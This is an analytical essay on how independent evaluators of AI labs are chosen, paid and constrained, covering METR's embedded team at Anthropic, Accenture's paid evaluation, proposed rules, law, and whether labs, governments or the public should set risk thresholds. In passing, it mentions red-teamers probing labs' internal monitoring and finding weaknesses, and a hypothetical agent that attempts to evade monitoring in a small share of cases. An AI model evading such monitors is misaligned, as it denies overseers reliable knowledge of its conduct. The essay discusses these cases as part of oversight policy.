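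METR can publish its views on Anthropic's level of risk, its incidents and its practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions of information in narrow categories defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

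These terms give METR considerable control over its report, but Anthropic still chose METR and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Neither Reuters nor Clubic reports any promise that METR would keep its access after a damaging report. If Anthropic retaliated by cutting off access, METR could say so publicly, which would embarrass the company.

It is also unclear how narrow the redaction categories are. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from METR's November assessment. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the assessment had begun long before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. But Anthropic's examples of commercially sensitive information are information about computing and training. If the new categories cover both, a report by the embedded team could lose much of the same evidence.

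METR's public comments on redactions may be very important. In a March review, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope, and tried to mark every conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. Readers still can't check that evidence, but they can see which conclusions they would have to take on METR's word.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom than METR, the only one in the highest of its three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic says it gives new partners less access at first so that it can find out whether they are competent and can keep secrets.

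Tiered access is a sensible way to protect information, but it also lets the company under review decide which evaluators advance. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after its current review. This may not affect SecureBio's findings at all, but a harsh review could lead Anthropic to deny it the promotion. The public also wouldn't know if Anthropic refused to let SecureBio publish part of its findings.

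### Paid and unpaid evaluators

One of Anthropic's own conditions is that an evaluator shouldn't depend on it financially. But in September the company announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that, in the same announcement, Anthropic described pooled or government funding as a better system. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards.

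Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. That is a large sum for AI evaluation, but Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion and could easily afford to lose the contract.

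Accenture's other business with Anthropic is probably the larger conflict of interest. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture therefore helps other companies adopt the model that Faculty evaluates. This conflict would exist even if Anthropic paid nothing for the evaluation, because a report that Claude was unsafe could make those customers hesitate.

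Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Accenture has a reputation to protect, and a scandal over a lenient evaluation might cost it more than it earns from Anthropic. But rating agencies had the same incentive, and their ratings still rose when issuers began to pay.

Scripps News reports that METR refuses payment from labs and relies on donations. It does accept free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments. With this funding, it could survive a break with any one lab, though it would lose access to that lab's models.

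Donations also come from people with interests. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt METR's independence because it came out of the AI safety movement, to which Anthropic also has close ties. This shared background doesn't show that METR is lenient, and some of Anthropic's harshest critics belong to the movement. But Anthropic's employees have pledged large sums to charity, and if METR ever relied on such gifts, its income would depend on the company's share price.

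The ties become easier to compare if one asks what each evaluator might lose by displeasing the company it assesses:

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it risks by displeasing the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor under the usual rules | The factory | The factory | Its contract |
| Gujarat auditor in the experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Very little |
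| Credit-rating agency | The bond's issuer | The bond's issuer | Future business |
| Resident bank examiner | The regulator | The regulator, partly from compulsory fees | Cooperation, but not access or pay |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government, by agreement with the lab | Taxpayers | Access before release |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors | Access |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Its contract, access and Accenture's partnership |

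Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, which Nvidia has bought. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so it would have a commercial interest in the success of a lab its subsidiary was evaluating. Large technology firms have the staff to evaluate a lab, but many are also its suppliers, customers or competitors.

### The talks over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters anonymously that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

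Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. One person told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had become easier by 8 October, and a week later the company announced terms that gave METR the right to publish without a veto. The change began before Reuters made the dispute public, so press coverage can't have started it.

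OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. It had also proposed that labs and assessors agree on scope and access before testing starts. That protects both sides from surprises, but an evaluator inside a lab is most useful when it finds something nobody thought to include in the agreement.

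The companies considered two other precautions that would make evaluators less independent. One was to have lab employees watch the embedded teams at work. Staff would then be less likely to share worries with an evaluator, especially after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. The other was to bar evaluators from working at more than one lab at a time. This would reduce leaks, but each evaluator would depend more on a single lab, and the public would lose comparisons between labs.

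Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter that September, asking for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR added that labs should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators should disclose redactions and limits on their access. These requests serve evaluators' interests, but they would also give readers more reason to trust the results.

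The arrangements have since developed unevenly. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo covers only four claims about subversion, a narrower scope than METR's at Anthropic. METR had listed no report from its embedded team by 23 November, so Anthropic's promise not to block publication remains untested.

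Anthropic's stock market listing that month also changed what financial independence requires. Before the listing, few people could buy shares, so an evaluator could avoid holding them fairly easily. Now an evaluator's staff can buy the shares or bet against them, and those working inside the company may learn of a serious incident before investors do. A rule against owning shares now also needs to cover bets on the share price and trading by people close to the staff.

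### Proposals for better terms

Brundage and colleagues recommended rules for several of these ties in January 2026. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with labs. Standard contracts would make it harder for labs to shop for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between labs and auditors. Auditors would choose their own measurements and criteria instead of checking only those the lab preferred. The lab could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

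The paper also proposes a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American nonprofit that inspects the accounting firms that audit listed companies. An AI version could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Such a body comes closest to providing the back-checks used in Gujarat, because somebody other than the lab would decide whether the auditor had done its job. The paper also calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor.

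Charnock and colleagues focus on evaluators who work inside a lab. They recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The lab would give evaluators any information they ask for unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them. It could redact sensitive material but not findings that were merely unflattering, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

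They also want someone to act on the findings. One senior employee would be accountable for the lab's response, and evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns to an oversight body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The lab would publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted. Later, the worst unresolved problems would go to a government body. If the lab can ignore an evaluator, publishing everything informs the public but doesn't make anyone safer.

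The proposals in both papers would help evaluators resist a lab they already work for, but would do less about who appoints them. A central body could assign each lab an evaluator from an approved list and pay the evaluators from a levy on all the labs. With so few qualified organisations, the assignment wouldn't be very random, but no lab could dismiss its evaluator or cut the evaluator's pay.

### What the law requires

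The law mostly leaves those choices to the labs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test models that could pose systemic risks. A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. Under the code, evaluators should also have appropriate access, but it doesn't settle what that means in practice.

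Illinois goes further with SB 315. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the precautions against them. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers must also "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with that section of the law. The developer hires the auditor, as the factories did in Gujarat. And because the audit checks compliance, a lab with a weak framework could pass by following it exactly.

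In California, a 2025 bill, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers or their models. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself in some lawsuits over harm. If developers could choose between certifiers, the certifiers would face the same temptation as rating agencies, with a more valuable certificate to offer. Another bill from that year, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors, a way to report their misconduct, and limits on auditors taking jobs with companies they had recently audited.

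Evaluators' independence would matter even more under a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who later explained the bill's aims. He said the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards, using an independent evaluator's assessment as support. He also said that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. thezvi considers the draft unacceptable, partly because it would override so much state law.

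A lab would gain far more from choosing a friendly evaluator if the evaluator's report could stop a release worth billions of dollars. Rules about who appoints and pays evaluators therefore matter more as evaluators' reports gain legal force. Neither the EU code nor SB 315 takes the choice of evaluator away from the company.

### Six people inside a large company

Six METR employees work at Anthropic, which has about 5,300 staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomed the arrangement but expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He also pointed out that large banks have bigger, rotating teams of examiners and decades of experience with the process.

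A small team can achieve a lot if it chooses where to look and the lab can't predict its choice. Suppose that evaluators inspect a random 5% of a company's safety records. If 20 records contain a serious breach, the evaluators have a 64% chance of finding at least one, and staff who know this have a reason to keep all the records in order. But if only one record contains a breach, the chance is 5%. The team might therefore discover that a lab routinely ignores its monitors and still miss the one decision that leads to a disaster.

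Small teams have already been useful. METR's pilot at Anthropic, which found flaws in the company's monitoring, took one person three weeks. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood noticed gaps in the data OpenAI had given them, and they received more complete transcripts on their last visit. They still couldn't query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure directly, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

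The other worry is that evaluators who spend months with a lab's staff will come to think like them, and may start to accept the same odd results as normal. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. That protects Anthropic's secrets, but colleagues with some distance from the company will find it harder to challenge the team's reasoning.

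The risk that evaluators will share a lab's assumptions seems worth taking when they examine its monitoring and internal agents, which outsiders can barely assess without access. The risk is harder to justify when they examine how released models behave, because people who have never met the lab's staff can already test that.

METR or Anthropic could also let a second team that doesn't work at the lab read the full report before publication and argue against it. Rotating the embedded staff would help too, but each person who left would take months of acquired knowledge about the company with them. If METR replaced two of the six each year, nobody would stay longer than three years, and at least four people would always know the company well.

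## Estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it

Even an independent evaluator with complete access to a lab has no special right to decide how much risk other people should bear. A surgeon usually knows the dangers of an operation better than the patient does, but the patient decides whether to have it. Expertise makes someone's estimate of a risk more likely to be right, but legitimacy, the right to choose on behalf of the people affected, comes from those people's consent or from a process they accept.

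No individual can refuse the risk of an AI catastrophe the way a patient can refuse surgery, so somebody has to decide for everyone. One example of a safety goal, from Ziosi and colleagues, is that no single failure should cause loss of life. Setting such a goal before measuring the risk makes it harder to pick a standard that the results already meet. But philosophers have long disagreed about how far people can separate estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it.

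### How much evidence is enough

Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison should demand much more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

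Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that setting off the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that. A lab that calls its model "safe enough" is also judging how sure it needs to be. Two people with identical test results can disagree about whether the model is safe enough because one of them cares more than the other about avoiding a disaster or a delay.

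Jeffrey (1956) concluded in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a scientist tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children needs to be surer that the batch is clean than a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys. No single verdict suits both, but the scientist can report the probability that the batch is clean and let each decide. In the same way, a lab could report the chance that an AI agent disobeys its instructions. A company that wants help drafting emails might accept that risk, while the operator of a power station might not.

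Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability is accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the biggest difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability. That difficulty is serious for AI catastrophes because there are no past cases to count. When Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by a model was "very low but not negligible", readers had to guess what probability they meant.

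### Values inside the estimate

Douglas (2000) made a stronger case against Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Scientists make uncertain choices long before they have a probability to report, and the people who use that probability may never hear about those choices. One of her examples is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. They gave female rats different doses for two years and then looked for tumours in slides of their livers. A pathologist re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a team of seven did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request.

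| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram) | Rats with liver tumours, 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 19% | 2% |
| 1 | 6% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 54% | 18% |
| 100 | 68% | 70% | 36% |

All three assessments found that the two higher doses caused tumours, but their tumour counts differed widely. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed among themselves about how to classify the slides, so they took majority votes. Calling a borderline slide cancerous could lead to unnecessary regulation, while calling it harmless could leave people exposed. Douglas argues that pathologists have to consider which mistake would be worse. After the 1990 assessment, Maine relaxed its rules on dioxin.

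Scientists also disagreed about whether any dose of dioxin was safe. The rats on the lowest dose had no more tumours than the undosed ones, but 50 rats may have been too few to reveal an effect. If the dose gave tumours to one extra rat in 100, there would be a 61% chance of no extra case in a group of 50. Countries that assumed a safe dose existed allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as those that didn't.

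People who test AI models face similar choices. Suppose testers read 1,000 records of an agent's work and find five clear attempts to evade monitoring, plus 40 cases that could be either evasion or clumsiness. They can report a rate of 0.5% or 4.5%, depending on how they classify the doubtful cases. A government that receives only one figure doesn't know that the testers have already made part of its decision.

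A defender of Jeffrey could say that the testers should report both figures, which works when only one choice is in doubt. An assessment with 20 such choices, each with two options, has more than a million possible combinations, so somebody has to decide which ones to show. Still, reporting a range is better than a single figure. When METR estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, it also published how much its estimate changed under different assumptions.

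Douglas thinks that values help decide how much evidence to demand and which way to lean in doubtful cases, but that they can't replace evidence. Wanting a model to be safe, for example, is no reason to believe that it is. Rudner thought scientists would be more objective if they stated their values openly.

### Two thresholds for the same risk

Another invented example shows how people can agree on a risk and still make different decisions. Suppose that a model is either safe or dangerous, and that *p* is the chance that it is dangerous. Holding back a safe model costs C_delay, and releasing a dangerous one costs C_harm. The expected cost of holding the model back is (1 − *p*) × C_delay, and the expected cost of releasing it is *p* × C_harm. Holding back is cheaper when:

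*p* > C_delay / (C_delay + C_harm)

Suppose delay means a loss of 1 for both the lab and society. A disaster would mean a loss of 9 for the lab, from lost sales and lawsuits, but a loss of 99 for society. Everyone agrees that the chance of danger is 5%.

| | Lab | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back above | 10% | 1% |
| Expected cost of release at 5% | 0.45 | 4.95 |
| Expected cost of holding back at 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
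| Decision | Release | Hold back |

An employee who uses the lab's costs would call this model safe enough, while a critic who uses society's costs would call it unsafe. They might accuse each other of ignorance or bias even though they agree on every fact. Giving the critic more access to the lab's data would settle the dispute only if it moved their shared estimate below 1% or above 10%.

Society isn't always more cautious than a lab. If a delay also kept useful medicines from patients, and society lost 11 as a result, society would hold back only if the risk were above 10%, as the lab does. Competition can make a lab less cautious. If a rival is about to release a similar model and the lab now loses 3 by delaying, its threshold rises from 10% to 25%, though its model is no safer.

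The formula needs a probability, which people may be unable to agree on. Jeffrey discussed an alternative rule by the statistician Abraham Wald, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In this example, following Wald's rule would mean holding the model back, however small the chance of danger. Jeffrey thought the rule too pessimistic for general use but sensible in some situations, and said nobody had worked out which ones.

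### How labs revise their own thresholds

Each lab sets thresholds in its own safety framework, decides whether its models have reached them, and can change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

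Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Firstpost reports that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

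Anthropic argues that if careful labs stop, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do useful safety research. Suppose five labs each add an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, for a total of 9.6%. If one stops, the total falls to 7.8%. But if losing its safety research raises the risk from each of the others to 2.5%, the total returns to 9.6%. Anthropic could therefore be right not to stop. But all five labs can use the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

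Under the February policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. If they rely heavily on the argument that other labs' models pose a risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust. None of these people answers to the public, which would bear the risk.

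In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic says it always intended the policy to be a living document. That is a fair defence of changing the details, but a promise to pause protects people only if the company keeps it even when pausing would hurt the company.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, revising its framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

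Anthropic has revised its policy four more times since February. By the time *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, the company had twice rewritten the threshold for automated research, which it later declared met. The July version excludes cases in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace is steady or slowing. Anthropic excludes these cases because it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway improvement. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

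In May, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The February version covered models that could significantly help well-supported teams build weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The new one covers models that can replace scarce, world-leading specialists in developing weapons with effects comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. The new threshold requires more help from the model but less damage from the weapon, so it isn't obvious whether more or fewer models would reach it.

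### Are early, rough rules better than none?

Frequent revision of a company's safety commitments may be a good sign. Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that AI companies should adopt rough commitments early and improve them through use, as they do with their products. He noted that Google DeepMind had called its 2024 framework exploratory and expected it to change significantly.

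Karnofsky's main reason is that full rigour could take decades. Nuclear regulators put numbers on a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core. Nobody can do the same for the risk that AI helps someone build a biological weapon, because there are no past incidents to study. Good evidence may not exist until dangerous models do. If critics demand full rigour before companies adopt any rules, there may be no rules while the risk grows. He suggested that critics look instead at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they leave open. Karnofsky has ties to Anthropic, but readers can assess this argument on its merits.

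The comparison with products works less well for rare catastrophes. OpenAI learned within days that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic, because users complained. A mistake in setting a threshold for catastrophic risk could go unnoticed for years, until it led to a catastrophe and it was too late to correct the threshold.

Karnofsky's argument also justifies some revisions better than others. A lab that finds a better way to recognise a dangerous model improves its estimate of *p*, and experience with models should help it do that. Most of Anthropic's changes to its thresholds between April and July were at least meant as improvements of this kind. In February, however, the company allowed itself to continue at a level of risk that would previously have required it to stop, and technical experience can't show that other people should accept that risk.

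A new definition can also raise the accepted risk without anyone saying so, as NASA's changing rules for turbine blades did. An outside evaluator could guard against this by applying both the old and new definitions to the same model and publishing both results.

### Labs, governments or the public

One argument for leaving decisions to labs is that their staff know the models best and can act quickly. Anthropic made four revisions between April and July, less time than most legislatures would need to pass one law. Labs also lose money if their models cause harm, because victims can sue and customers can leave. A lab that knows its competitors well may also be able to tell whether a delay would give the lead to a less careful one.

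But knowledge doesn't give a lab legitimacy, and legal liability has limits. In the invented example, if courts made the lab pay for the whole loss of 99, its threshold would fall to society's 1%. If the lab had only 15 in assets, it couldn't lose more than that, so its threshold would be about 6% and it would still release the model at 5%. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no courts to enforce liability. Competition also gives a lab a reason to accept more risk, as Anthropic's explanation for its February change shows.

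Governments can set one rule for every lab in their territory, so that a careful company doesn't fall behind its competitors by waiting. Voters can also remove a government. As a precedent, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal in 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death for people living near a plant. Engineers can estimate whether a plant meets that goal without deciding what the goal should be. Anthropic itself has written that it is probably best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

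The main objection is that governments have interests of their own, including staying ahead of other countries, and most of the people exposed to a global catastrophe can't vote in American elections. Governments also depend on labs for expertise. GovAI notes that the labs' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. When California fines a lab for violating its own framework, the state is enforcing a limit the lab chose.

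The public could help choose the limit directly, for example through citizens' panels. Surveys suggest that the public would choose differently from AI researchers. The two groups seem to agree more about what could go wrong than about whether AI is worth the risk. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier survey. Both groups named the same three leading harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

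The comparison is rough, since the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later. The gap may also reflect different expectations, not only different values. Of the people in the British survey, 36% expected AI to have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. If the 36% are wrong, they might set the limit too low and lose benefits they would have wanted.

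That is the strongest objection to involving the public directly, because people can't weigh a risk well if they misunderstand what they would get in return. A citizens' panel could hear from experts before deciding, but its organisers would have to choose them, and much of the evidence would still come from the labs.
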